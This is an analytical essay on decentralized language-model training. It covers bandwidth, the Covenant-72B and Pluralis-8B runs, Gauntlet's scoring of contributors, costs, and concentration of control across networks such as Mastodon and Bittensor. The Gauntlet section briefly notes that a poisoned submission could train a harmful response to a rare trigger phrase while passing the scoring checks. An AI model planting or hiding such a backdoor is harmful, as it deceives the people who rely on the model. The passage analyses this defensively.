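Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes at a time. Lidin and colleagues report that they then spent an average of 70 seconds communicating, so the GPUs were in use 94.5 percent of the time. The paper assumes no node uploads faster than 110 megabits a second or downloads faster than 500.

These numbers can't all be right if a node is a whole participant. Even with 146-fold compression, a pseudo-gradient is about 2 gigabytes and takes 2.4 minutes to upload at 110 megabits a second. Downloading pseudo-gradients from 19 other participants would take another 10 minutes. The GPUs would then have trained only about 62 percent of the time.

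The 70 seconds are plausible if "node" means a single GPU. Lidin and colleagues don't define the term, but each participant had at least eight GPUs. With eight times the bandwidth, the upload in an average round would take 18 seconds and the downloads 64 seconds, and some of these transfers could overlap. They also cite an earlier run with 8 billion weights and a reported time of 12 seconds, but under the same compression, one upload at 110 megabits per second would have taken 16 seconds.

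If the limits apply to each GPU, a participant could upload at 880 megabits a second and download at 4 gigabits. Data centers have such connections, but few homes do.

### Splitting the model across machines

Every Covenant participant also had to hold the entire model in memory. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes for each weight and the values stored with it, or about 1.2 terabytes for this model, so the project expected each participant to have a server with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which costs several hundred thousand dollars.

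Pluralis instead divides the model's layers among machines, as Petals does for running a finished model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained Pluralis-8B this way, with its 32 layers split into seven stages. A coordinating program, which needs no GPU, sends a passage of text to a machine that holds the first stage. It then sends the result to a machine that holds the second, and so on up to the seventh, which compares the model's predictions with the real text. The program then returns to the same machines in reverse order, and each works out the gradient for its own layers. About 745 of these programs ran at once, giving faster machines more work and skipping any that failed.

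The results that pass between stages are large. The model represents each word fragment with 5,120 numbers, so a passage of 4,096 fragments comes to 671 megabits, which takes 3.4 seconds to send at 200 megabits a second. Pluralis made these signals 100 times smaller by limiting what the layers can produce. Each layer adds its output to a running total that passes through the model. Pluralis writes the matrix that produces this output as

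*W* = *Z* × *U*ᵀ

where *U* has 5,120 rows and only about 51 columns, and is the same for every layer. Training adjusts *Z*. Since every layer's contribution has this form, 51 numbers per word fragment are enough to describe the total. The sender multiplies by *U* to get those 51 numbers, and the receiver multiplies by *U*ᵀ to recover all 5,120. Nothing is lost, because both sides already know the one part of the total that doesn't fit this form.

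The restriction makes the model less flexible. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion adjustable weights, compared with about 12 billion for the same design without the restriction. In a test of a model with about 1 billion weights, the loss matched that of a centralized run for 10,000 steps.

Several machines hold copies of each stage, and these copies diverge as they train on different text. Every 20 steps, the machines average 5 percent of their weights, so it takes 400 steps to cover them all. They keep training during the averaging. When the average arrives, each machine calculates the difference between that average and the values it had sent, then adds this difference to its current weights, which preserves what it has learned in the meantime.

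Larger models are in one respect easier to split across machines. Doubling the number of values per word fragment doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the calculation within them, so machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting. Adding stages reduces this benefit, because each passage must then cross the internet more times.

### What the runs produced

| | INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Covenant-72B (2026) | Pluralis-8B (2026) |
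|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training text, in word fragments | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Machines at once | Up to 14 servers | 16.9 servers on average | About 60 from contributors and 44 from Pluralis |
| Hardware per participant | Eight H100 GPUs | At least eight B200 GPUs | One GPU with at least 24 GB of memory |
| Who could join | Approved partners | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with an accepted GPU, if there was room |
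| Reported efficiency | 82% of time spent training | 94.5% of time spent training | 63% of a centralized cluster's output |

The efficiency figures measure different things. The first two count only the time GPUs spent waiting for communication. The Pluralis-8B figure compares how much text the run processed per unit of computing power with the same ratio for an H100 cluster, so it also reflects slow connections, uneven hardware and repeated calculations.

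Covenant-72B had at least 70 different participants over the run. Lidin and colleagues compare the model with K2, which has 65 billion weights, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, both trained in data centers. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Subject | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many fields | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
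| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| HellaSwag | How a scene continues | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | Whom or what a sentence refers to | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| PIQA | Everyday physics | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | Applying science facts | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |

Covenant-72B comes close to LLaMA-2-70B but trails it on five of the seven tests. It was trained on little more than half as much text. However, Meta released LLaMA 2 in July 2023, and Covenant-72B's text came from a later and more carefully filtered collection. Its lead on MMLU also depends on a short final training phase on selected text, including instructions, code and mathematics, which raised its score from 62.5 to 67.1. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, so it can't show how much training over the internet lowered the model's quality.

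It does show that strangers with rented or borrowed servers can produce a usable large model, though not a leading one. In March 2023, OpenAI had already reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU with a few worked examples in each prompt. The earlier internet runs did much worse. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent, and Consilience, an unfinished model from Nous Research with 40 billion weights, scored 24.2 percent, about the same as guessing.

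Pluralis-8B was trained for 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, on 330 contributed machines. Besides its GPU, each machine needed 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, a 200-megabit download speed and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. Gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, were used in 55 percent of the machines, and the L40S, a data-center card, in 22 percent. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of memory, far more than a gaming computer has, so many contributors were probably using servers.

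Pluralis supplied a large share of the computing power. It ran every machine in the first and last stages, and four in each of the five middle stages. If its middle-stage machines had the same GPUs as its others, the company provided over half of the total. Its machines also did all the averaging. Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

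Contributors came and went throughout training, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Newcomers started with out-of-date weights and spent 500 steps catching up before their work counted, which took almost seven hours at about 50 seconds a step. Around step 40,000, many contributors left at once, but the loss recovered within a few thousand steps.

Pluralis-8B's final loss was 2.41 after 60,000 steps. A centralized run on the same text lasted only 27,000 steps and had a slightly lower loss over those steps. Both runs used compressed signals and sparse averaging, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable machines but not of the compression.

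Pluralis had more volunteers than it could use, whereas Diaspora had too few users and Golem has too few customers. Only 208 of 612 would-be contributors, counted by internet address, ever got in. The run had room for about 60 at a time, and 89 percent of the rejected requests came when it was full. Numbers were limited partly because more copies of a stage are harder to keep in agreement. Pluralis declined to add machines to its slowest stage, the last one, because it expected the harm from extra drift to outweigh the gain in speed. Still, 612 is a small number, and only tens of would-be contributors were trying to join on a typical day.

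### How Gauntlet scores strangers' work

Covenant-72B let anyone with the hardware submit pseudo-gradients, so it needed a way to reject bad ones. Gauntlet, the scoring system that ran on Bittensor, tests whether a submission improves the model. It does not repeat participants' calculations.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, explain the test. A validator measures the model's loss *L* on a small sample of text *D*, applies a small part *b* of one participant's pseudo-gradient, and measures the loss again:

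score = *L*(*w*, *D*) − *L*(*w* − *b* × Δᵢ, *D*)

A useful submission lowers the loss and gets a positive score. Because these scores vary a lot between rounds, the validator uses them only to rank the participants it has just tested. It then updates a long-running rating for each, somewhat like a chess rating. In the system's first public run, the validator tested five participants a round.

A participant could cheat by copying someone else's submission. To detect this, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own text and runs the test twice, once on that text and once on text chosen at random. Someone who trained on the assigned text should usually improve the model more on that text than on the random text. The validator records +1 when this happens and −1 when it doesn't, and keeps a running average. A copied submission does better on the copier's assigned text only about half the time,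 so the copier's average stays near zero.

Checks that need less computation catch participants who submit late, use the wrong format or have fallen behind the shared model. Each failure cuts the running average by a quarter, so five in a row reduce it to less than a quarter of its earlier value. A participant's score is its rating multiplied by this average.

Each participant is paid in proportion to the square of the gap between its score and the lowest score. A participant 2 points above the lowest score earns as much as four participants 1 point above it combined. This encourages people to combine their GPUs behind one strong submission instead of registering many weak ones. It also favors those who can afford more hardware.

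Gauntlet's first public run trained a model with 1.2 billion weights. It scored about the same on three standard tests as a model from ordinary training. Lidin and colleagues estimate that participants processed between 100 and 200 billion word fragments, compared with 120 billion in the ordinary run, so we can't tell whether the participants used their computing power as efficiently.

Scoring also wastes some work. During the Covenant run, an average of 24.4 participants made submissions each round, and the validator selected 16.9. The organizers wanted a few spare participants to replace anyone who dropped out. If all the unused submissions were honest work, the share of GPU time that improved the model falls from 94.5 percent to about 65 percent.

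Some attacks can get past these tests. An extremely large pseudo-gradient could ruin the average before its sender's rating dropped, so Gauntlet rescales submissions to keep any one from dominating. Subtle sabotage is harder to stop, because a submission that improved the model on ordinary text while training a harmful response to a rare phrase might well earn a good score.

### Reinforcement learning needs less communication

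After a model has learned from text, developers often improve its reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model generates several solutions to a problem, and a program scores them. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring solutions.

Most of this work is generating text, which many machines can do independently. A solution of 10,000 word fragments is only about 40 kilobytes, so sending it back takes a few thousandths of a second even at 110 megabits a second. The machines also need new weights from time to time. For a model with 32 billion weights at 2 bytes each, this means a 64-gigabyte download, which takes 17 minutes at 500 megabits a second. But they can keep generating solutions with the old version during the download, because training still works when solutions come from a version a few steps out of date.

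Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI calls the largest decentralized run of its kind. More than 800 machines generated solutions to improve QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model. The system discarded groups of solutions that all scored the same, since they don't show what to change. Discarding them meant generating more text for each training step, so the scattered machines did four times as much computing as those that updated the weights.

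Reinforcement learning therefore suits scattered machines better than training from scratch, but it requires an already trained model. Prime Intellect's next, larger run, INTELLECT-3, was centralized. Epoch AI thinks the run's success could still lead to larger decentralized runs.

### The cost of adding participants

Training many copies separately has another problem, which faster communication doesn't solve. If ten participants start from the same weights and each train for 30 steps, averaging their results produces a worse model than training one copy for 300 steps. Each copy trains without the others' updates, so much of the work overlaps or cancels out.

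Epoch AI estimates that going from one participant to eight under DiLoCo costs as much quality as dividing the computing power by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the penalty for *N* participants is

1.5^(ln *N* / ln 8)

This implies that Covenant-72B's 17 participants would need about 1.7 times as much computing power as a centralized run to produce an equally good model. The multiple rises to about 2.5 for 100 participants and 6 for 10,000. The sixfold figure is Epoch AI's own rough estimate.

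The estimate of 1.5 comes from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), which also reports that in many settings DiLoCo produced a better model than ordinary training from the same amount of text, with over 100 times less communication. This is consistent with the penalty, which compares DiLoCo with eight participants to DiLoCo with one, not to ordinary training.

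Sarfi and colleagues tested larger groups on their 512-million-weight model, with 50 steps between exchanges. The table shows the final loss, using SparseLoCo's best setting for each group size.

| Participants | Ordinary training | DiLoCo | SparseLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.69 | 2.81 | 2.78 |
| 16 | 2.69 | 2.87 | 2.80 |
| 32 | 2.69 | 2.93 | 2.88 |

SparseLoCo loses less quality than DiLoCo at every size tested, but its quality still drops as more participants join. The tests stop at 32 participants, so the penalty with 10,000 could be quite different.

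Splitting the model may reduce the penalty, which depends on the number of copies and not directly on the number of machines. Pluralis-8B used about 100 machines at once but had at most about 16 copies of any stage. If Epoch AI's rule applied to this method, the penalty for 10,000 machines arranged as 100 copies of a 100-stage model would be 2.5 instead of 6. However, each passage of text would have to cross the internet many more times.

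Researchers are also changing which machines communicate. In *SPICE* (2026), each machine exchanges model updates with only some of the others. When bandwidth was tight, sending fewer updates to more machines gave better results than sending more updates to fewer machines. It also limited the loss of quality as the number of copies of the model grew.

Epoch AI expects bandwidth won't limit the size of these runs anytime soon, although nobody has tested all the remedies together at scale. A network can also make up for lost quality by training for longer or adding machines. But a sixfold penalty would be expensive for projects whose largest runs, by Epoch AI's count in December 2025, had used about a thousandth as much computing as the biggest company models.

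## Capital: can a decentralized network gather enough computing?

A Mastodon instance for a few dozen people can run on a server rented for tens of dollars a month, and its users can immediately exchange posts with users of the other 8,700 or so instances. Each new administrator pays for their own server, so nobody has to raise a large sum. Even if the average instance cost $50 a month, the whole network would cost only about $5 million a year.

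A frontier model needs far more money, and needs it before anyone can use the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models*, from Pluralis, puts the cost of training at hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that, at 2025 prices, data centers drawing 10 gigawatts would cost $90 billion to build and about $150 billion to fill with chips, a total of $24 billion per gigawatt. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent well over $300 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI.

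A smaller budget is also a greater handicap in AI than in social networking. Mastodon would still work with a tenth of its instances, but a tenth of the computing used for a frontier model would train only a model whose equivalent people can probably download free elsewhere.

### What Covenant-72B cost

A common rule for estimating training computation is six operations per weight for each word fragment: two to process the fragment and four to calculate the gradient. For Covenant-72B this gives

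6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Based on the batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report, the run lasted about 80 days. With 135 GPUs contributing on average, that is 260,000 GPU-hours, or about $1 million at an assumed rental price of $4 per GPU-hour. Including the participants whose submissions the validator didn't select brings the total to about $1.5 million.

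The same figures imply a speed of about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Epoch AI's figure for Covenant's network is 9 × 10¹⁷. At that speed the run would have taken six days, so Epoch's figure is probably the chips' theoretical maximum.

Covenant's run drew fewer participants than its organizers had planned for. Engineers normally shrink training steps on a preset schedule, but the organizers kept the step size constant for 13,500 steps so that the smaller group had time to get through the training text. A shortage of machines can therefore delay a run without ending it, though competitors keep improving in the meantime.

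### Closing a thousandfold gap

In December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest internet training runs at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. It estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released that July, took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 1,000 times as much. But internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest company runs were growing fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink to a quarter of its size every year and close after

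ln(1,000) / ln(20 / 5) ≈ 5.0 years

Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000 times. Counting from December 2025, and if nothing slowed it down, decentralized training would catch up between the end of 2030 and the middle of 2031.

The answer depends heavily on the growth rate. Growth of 600,000-fold over a full five years would be 14-fold a year, not 20-fold. The table assumes that the frontier keeps growing fivefold a year.

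| Yearly growth of internet runs | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 20-fold | 5.0 |
| 14-fold | 6.7 |
| 10-fold | 10 |
| 5-fold | Never |

Since frontier training runs are growing too, catching up takes much more than a thousandfold increase. Growing 20-fold a year for five years would mean a run 3.2 million times as large as those of 2025. That pace is easy when a network grows from one server to 20, but much harder when it must grow from 100,000 to 2 million.

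### Folding@home, Bitcoin and idle chips

To judge how far the growth could go, Epoch AI looked at how much computing other decentralized projects had gathered and how much exists worldwide.

| Yardstick | What exists or existed | Training run it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Folding@home | 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, 4% of Grok 4's total |
| Bitcoin | About $30 billion of mining machines and sites | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times Grok 4's total, if the same money bought AI chips |
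| AI chips worldwide | The equivalent of 15.7 million H100 GPUs | Unknown, because it depends on how many are idle and available |

Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak in spring 2020, when people joined to help research COVID-19, it was faster than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Few causes attract as many volunteers as a pandemic does. The volunteers' computers could also work on separate pieces of a simulation without constantly exchanging results.

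Bitcoin's mining chips can't train a model, but the money spent on them suggests that people will buy $30 billion of equipment to earn a token, provided that others want the token enough to keep its price up. Bittensor's emissions were worth only about $450 million a year at the token's March 2026 price. At that rate, paying for a one-gigawatt site would take 53 years.

Idle chips would be the cheapest source of computing. Borrowing a tenth of the world's AI chips would give a network five times as many as the largest data centers, which hold about 300,000 H100-equivalents. But large cloud companies and AI developers own most of these chips and have little reason to lend them to a competitor. Epoch AI thinks decentralized projects will get only a fraction.

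Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. Because runs could also last longer, each could use 50 to 5,000 times as much computing. Epoch AI says this leaves room for three to six more years of growth at the current pace, but that estimate looks too high. At 20-fold a year, runs would be 50 times as large in 1.3 years and 5,000 times as large in 2.8 years. In those 2.8 years the frontier would grow almost 100-fold, so even the Bitcoin-sized network would still be about 20 times behind, and it would fall further behind once its growth slowed.

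Epoch AI therefore doubts that decentralized developers can gather enough machines this decade, although it thinks the methods would work at that scale. It adds that even with equal computing, the methods that save bandwidth would leave those developers with a somewhat worse model.

### Little growth in 2026

Epoch AI's trend implied a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026. Covenant-72B, the largest internet run with published details, used a twenty-fifth of that. It was already under way when Epoch AI published its estimate. Pluralis-8B, which finished in June, used 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, a sixteenth of what Covenant-72B used. If the frontier has kept to its own trend, the gap between frontier and internet runs has widened from 1,000-fold to about 5,000-fold.

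One year is a short test, and a single large run could restore the trend. The team that took over Covenant's subnet on Bittensor announced a run with 1 trillion weights for May 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). It is unclear whether that run took place.

A donor provided the computing for a bigger open model than any internet run has produced. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife with the donation. Marin publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it goes. The model has 535 billion weights but uses only 23 billion of them for each word fragment, a design called a mixture of experts. Training it on 18 trillion fragments takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Open Athena expected this stage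 to finish on 1 December.

| Run | Who supplied the machines | FLOP | Grok 4's total is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Approved partners | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 times |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Strangers earning tokens | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 times |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Volunteers and Pluralis | 3.1 × 10²² | 16,000 times |
| Marin 535B (begun 2026) | A foundation | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 200 times |

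*ImportAI 449*, an issue of the newsletter Import AI, describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but seems a bit old-fashioned in 2026. I think that is about what to expect from a $1 million run.

### Who pays when anyone can download the model?

Releasing a model's weights for free weakens the incentive to contribute to its training. Suppose the finished model would be worth $100,000 to a small company, and a $10,000 contribution would raise the chance that the run succeeds from 50 to 51 percent. If everyone gets the weights, the contribution gains the company only 1 percent of $100,000, or $1,000, so it does better to wait and hope others pay. If only contributors can use the model, contributing gains the company 51 percent of $100,000, or $51,000.

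Some people contribute anyway. Volunteers who got into the Pluralis-8B run had typically been trying for 5.8 hours, and about half of them came back for another turn. Contributors could see their scores and rankings. But they filled only about 60 places for 34 days, about 49,000 GPU-hours in total. At $1 an hour, a generous price for the gaming cards that many of them used, the computing they donated was worth less than $50,000.

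The total was so small because the network had too few chips, not because its connections were slow. During the run's most stable period, the chips delivered 24 percent of their rated speed, according to Avraham and colleagues, not far below the 30 percent that Epoch AI assumes for a large data center. Matching Grok 4's total in 100 days would take about 6,500 networks of that size, or 650,000 machines, without counting the loss of quality that comes with more participants.

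Valued at these rental prices, the computing power that tokens raised for Covenant-72B was about 20 times what volunteers gave to Pluralis-8B. But tokens are an unsteady source of money. In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company that organized the Covenant-72B run, left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Covenant AI's founder called the promise that no single entity controls the network "a lie". Covenant AI accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending its emissions, which Steeves denied having the power to do. The token's price fell 15 percent after the announcement, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). With emissions fixed, that means 15 percent less money for machines, even for people uninvolved in the dispute.

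The trillion-weight plan would also have strained the budget. The model would have 14 times as many weights as Covenant-72B, so training it on the same amount of text would cost about $14 million. Developers usually increase the text in proportion to the weights, which would raise the cost to about 190 times that of Covenant-72B, or nearly $200 million. All of Bittensor's miners together would earn about $186 million a year at March's price. A mixture of experts would cost considerably less to train.

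### Governments and consortia

Public money can also pay for open models. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes work on pretraining a model with about 1 trillion weights on shared public machines in the European Union. Like Marin's donor, a government can supply in one decision what a volunteer network would have to collect from thousands of people. The project then depends on that single funder, which can decline to fund the next model.

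A consortium splits the cost of a training run among its members. If 50 governments, universities and companies share a $1 billion run equally, each pays $20 million, which many of them could afford. But next year's frontier run may need five times as much computing, and better chips will offset only part of the added cost.

The most ambitious attempt is the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*. The Alliance is a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organizations, with AI pioneer Yann LeCun as its chief science advisor. Members would train a shared model while keeping sensitive data on their own machines and sending back only the changed weights. They would have the right to build their own versions from the result. Members have a reason to contribute even if outsiders can use the shared model, because they influence what it learns and can include languages or records that nobody else has.

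About 30 researchers and institutional partners met in Paris in May 2026 to plan Project Tapestry. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, Anthony Annunziata of IBM told them that the main challenge was organizing their collaboration, because the institutions present already held a lot of data, computing and money. The meeting still listed data, computing and funding as obstacles, along with governance.

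In the first test, which the AI Alliance reported on 1 September, four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models without moving their data. The Indian site had more GPUs and a faster network than the Australian one, so it finished first and took in only a couple of updates from its partner. In another comparison, the sites did the same amount of training but merged their weights half as often, and the result was about a third worse. Partners with very different budgets may therefore gain less from working together than one would expect from their combined computing.

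The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* has not yet raised the capital for a frontier model. It plans a small model by the end of 2026 and a frontier-scale effort no earlier than summer 2027, if it has enough computing, data and money by then. Its technical site suggests starting from somebody else's open-weight model and moving to the consortium's own once the consortium has the resources.

### Charging for a model that nobody can copy

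Pluralis wants contributors to earn their money back from customers, which requires a model that people can use only through the network. Pluralis splits the model across machines, so an ordinary participant holds only a few layers. But someone could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every layer.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* proposes changing the pieces so that those from different times don't fit together. Let *V* be the last matrix of one stage and *U* the first matrix of the next. The two machines pick a random matrix *T* that has an inverse, and replace *V* with *V* × *T* and *U* with *T*⁻¹ × *U*. The model still gives the same answers, because

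(*V* × *T*) × (*T*⁻¹ × *U*) = *V* × *U*

They then delete *T* and later repeat the process with a new *T*. A thief who copied the first stage on Monday and the second on Friday would be missing all the changes made in between.

Pluralis tested this on two models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights. Changing the matrices 10,000 times had almost no effect on the quality of the models' predictions, and changing them every 30 seconds made answers 3 percent slower. A thief could still repair mismatched pieces by training them further, but this took at least 60 percent as much text as training from scratch.

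The method assumes that no participant controls a large share of the machines, but Pluralis controlled a large share in the Pluralis-8B run. It had machines in every stage, and the run saved the model to cloud storage every 500 steps, so the company could have put the whole model together. A future network would have to do without such an operator or trust it not to keep a copy.

The network would also need customers. A training run that cost $1 billion and stayed competitive for one year would have to earn $1 billion that year, about 380 times what Render's customers spend, plus the cost of answering questions. Customers will pay only if the model is better than the ones they can download, so the network would have to come close to the frontier before it had any revenue to fund the work. Competitors could also train cheaper models on the model's answers without access to its weights.

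Even if the network succeeded, users could not run the model at home or keep an old version, and the network could raise its prices or refuse to serve them. It might still be better than a single company if many people shared the ownership, but it would not provide an AI that nobody can withdraw.

### Large companies can use the same methods

Google DeepMind keeps improving its DiLoCo method for Google's own use. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a version in which separate groups of chips train without waiting for one another. Google used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization.

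In simulations with eight data centers, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth instead of 198. When hardware often failed, it used 88 percent of its capacity for useful training, compared with 27 percent for the conventional method. In real tests, models trained the two ways scored almost the same, 64.1 and 64.4 percent. The method can also combine older and newer chips in one run and use spare capacity wherever Google has it.

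Decentralized projects had hoped to offer the advantages of cheap connections, mixed hardware, and otherwise idle machines. Google gets these advantages without having to check the work of strangers, and it has far more idle machines.

Big companies can afford better connections too. Epoch AI worked out how a company could link 23 sites across the eastern United States, with a combined 10 gigawatts of power, using 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the sites, and would add at most five days to a 100-day training run. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power for them. Slow links were an obstacle for everyone, so faster ones don't give decentralized networks an advantage over big companies.

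Prime Intellect has moved closer to an ordinary cloud company. It had already trained INTELLECT-3 centrally, and by October 2026 it was selling training, inference and computing power on its website. Thomas, Müller and Karten (2026) report in *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* that the company's coding agent, launched in August, had been downloaded more than 300,000 times and had processed over 8 trillion word fragments. To rewrite the agent's software, the company ran more than 2,000 agents on GLM-5.3, another developer's model, through its own hosted service.

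Prime Intellect's customers deal with one company that runs the service for them, though it may well rent its chips from many suppliers and may not have given up on decentralized training. Spotify and Skype moved to their own servers once they could afford them, and Prime Intellect seems to have found that hosted services are easier to sell than a place in a training run.

### The investors' case

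In *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, Jake Brukhman (2026), the founder of the crypto investment firm CoinFund, calls decentralized networks a third competitor to the United States and China and says they are closing the gap faster than either country. CoinFund has backed companies in this field, so Brukhman stands to gain if readers agree.

The claim about speed fits the growth rates that Epoch AI measured up to 2025 but not the runs of 2026. Brukhman's economic argument is better. He estimates that roughly 80 percent of US AI start-ups build on China's open-source models, and he thinks decentralized training could solve a structural economic problem in that ecosystem. Companies that give away expensive weights have to make their money elsewhere, and they may stop releasing them when it no longer suits their business. A network that paid its contributors could continue without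 those companies, but the proposal so far is to fund those payments by no longer giving the weights away.

Decentralized projects also don't need to match frontier models to be useful. Epoch AI expects better chips and more efficient methods to keep these projects from falling too far behind, and thinks they could produce larger open models than exist today. The cheapest route is to improve an existing open-weight model with reinforcement learning, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-2, because the model's original developer has already paid for the most expensive part of training. This approach needs far less capital, but it depends on companies or governments continuing to release strong models.

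## Who controls a decentralized network

A handful of people can decide what a network's machines run, even when thousands of people own those machines. Raising enough money for a shared model therefore leaves open who will control it.

Some of this concentration starts with newcomers, who have to pick a server before they know anything about them. Most take the largest one or whichever the app suggests. Since 2023, Mastodon's app has steered new users to mastodon.social, a server run by the organization that develops the software.

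Large servers also take less work per user to run. An urgent security repair takes an administrator about as long on an instance with 77 monthly users, Mastodon's average, as on one with 100,000. If the repair takes an hour, the administrators of the network's 8,699 instances together spend 8,699 hours on it. Moderation works the same way, since a team that identifies a spammer once can protect everyone on its server. Finally, most administrators install whatever software the main developers release.

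### Mastodon's big servers and Bluesky's one company

Zia and colleagues found that the largest 25 percent of Mastodon instances received 96 percent of the users they tracked in the 2022 migration from Twitter. They call this a centralization paradox and warn that Mastodon could become semi-centralized.

The network is less concentrated than the figure suggests. The sample covered 2,879 instances, so the largest quarter is about 720 separately run servers. The other 2,159 had about 5,400 users in total, an average of two or three each, and 13 percent of all the instances had a single user. A count that includes so many personal servers will always look lopsided. Mastodon.social is a better reason for concern, because it drew more migrants than any other instance and its operator also writes the Mastodon software.

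Some users later moved from general instances such as mastodon.social to specialist ones for historians or AI researchers. Users who move can take their followers along, but their old posts may not appear on the new account, as Jeong and colleagues point out.

Bluesky has fewer operators for its key services, and the company runs the main version of all four. A user's host stores each post, and a relay gathers new posts from all hosts into one stream. An index reads that stream, counts likes, attaches replies and builds the feeds that people see. A directory records which host holds each account. About 97 percent of new accounts open on the company's own hosts.

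Bluesky's design does give users a way out. Their identifiers aren't tied to a particular host, so they can move without losing their names or followers. Other groups can run relays and indexes, and Blacksky, a community of Black users, has built its own. In 2025 the company also announced a plan to hand the directory to an independent Swiss association. But these options help only if another host, relay and index are already working when users need them.

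### How Google left the chat federation

Chat once worked across companies much as email does. Google Talk, launched in 2005, used an open protocol called XMPP, and from January 2006 its users could exchange messages with people on independent XMPP servers. The small servers benefited greatly because their users could now reach everyone with a Gmail account.

In May 2013 Google introduced Hangouts, a replacement for Google Talk that could not exchange messages with outside servers. As Gmail users switched, people on independent servers lost contact with them. The independent servers hadn't changed anything, but most of the people their users wanted to reach had been using Google's service.

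That same week, Google's chief executive, Larry Page, complained that Microsoft had connected its email service to Google's chat without letting Google connect in return. Google's old Talk service kept some links to other servers open for a while, but in 2014 many independent operators began refusing unencrypted connections between servers, the only kind Google's servers supported.

XMPP had few users before Google adopted it, and independent servers still run it today, so it would be an overstatement to say that Google killed it. But its history shows that a federation depends on its largest member, which loses little by leaving. Mastodon is now in a similar position with Threads, which lets users share posts with Mastodon and has more than 700 times as many monthly users.

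### Two ways to measure concentration

The **Gini coefficient** measures how unequally people hold something. It is the average gap between two holders picked at random, divided by twice the average holding:

*G* = (sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all pairs) / (2 × *n*² × average)

Here *x*ᵢ is the amount holder *i* owns, *n* is the number of holders, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If everyone owns the same amount, *G* is 0. If one person in a large group owns everything, *G* is close to 1.

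The **smallest majority coalition** is the smallest number of holders who together own more than half of the tokens. Two networks with 20 tokens each can illustrate why it is the more useful figure for voting.

| Holdings of five wallets | Gini coefficient | Smallest majority coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 16, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1 wallet |
| 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 2 wallets |

Both networks have a Gini coefficient of 0.6, but one wallet controls the first, while decisions in the second require two wallets to agree. The coefficient also rises when empty wallets join. Adding 95 to the second network raises it to 0.98, although the same two wallets still make every decision.

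Neither measure distinguishes wallets from people. One person may own many wallets, which makes control look more dispersed than it is. An exchange may hold tokens for thousands of customers in one wallet. This exaggerates the concentration of ownership, but not of voting power if the exchange casts the votes.

### What the Bittensor study found

Lui and Sun applied these measures to Bittensor, where stake determines how much a validator's scores count. They collected 6.7 million daily records covering 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets. In the median subnet, the top 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets could form a majority.

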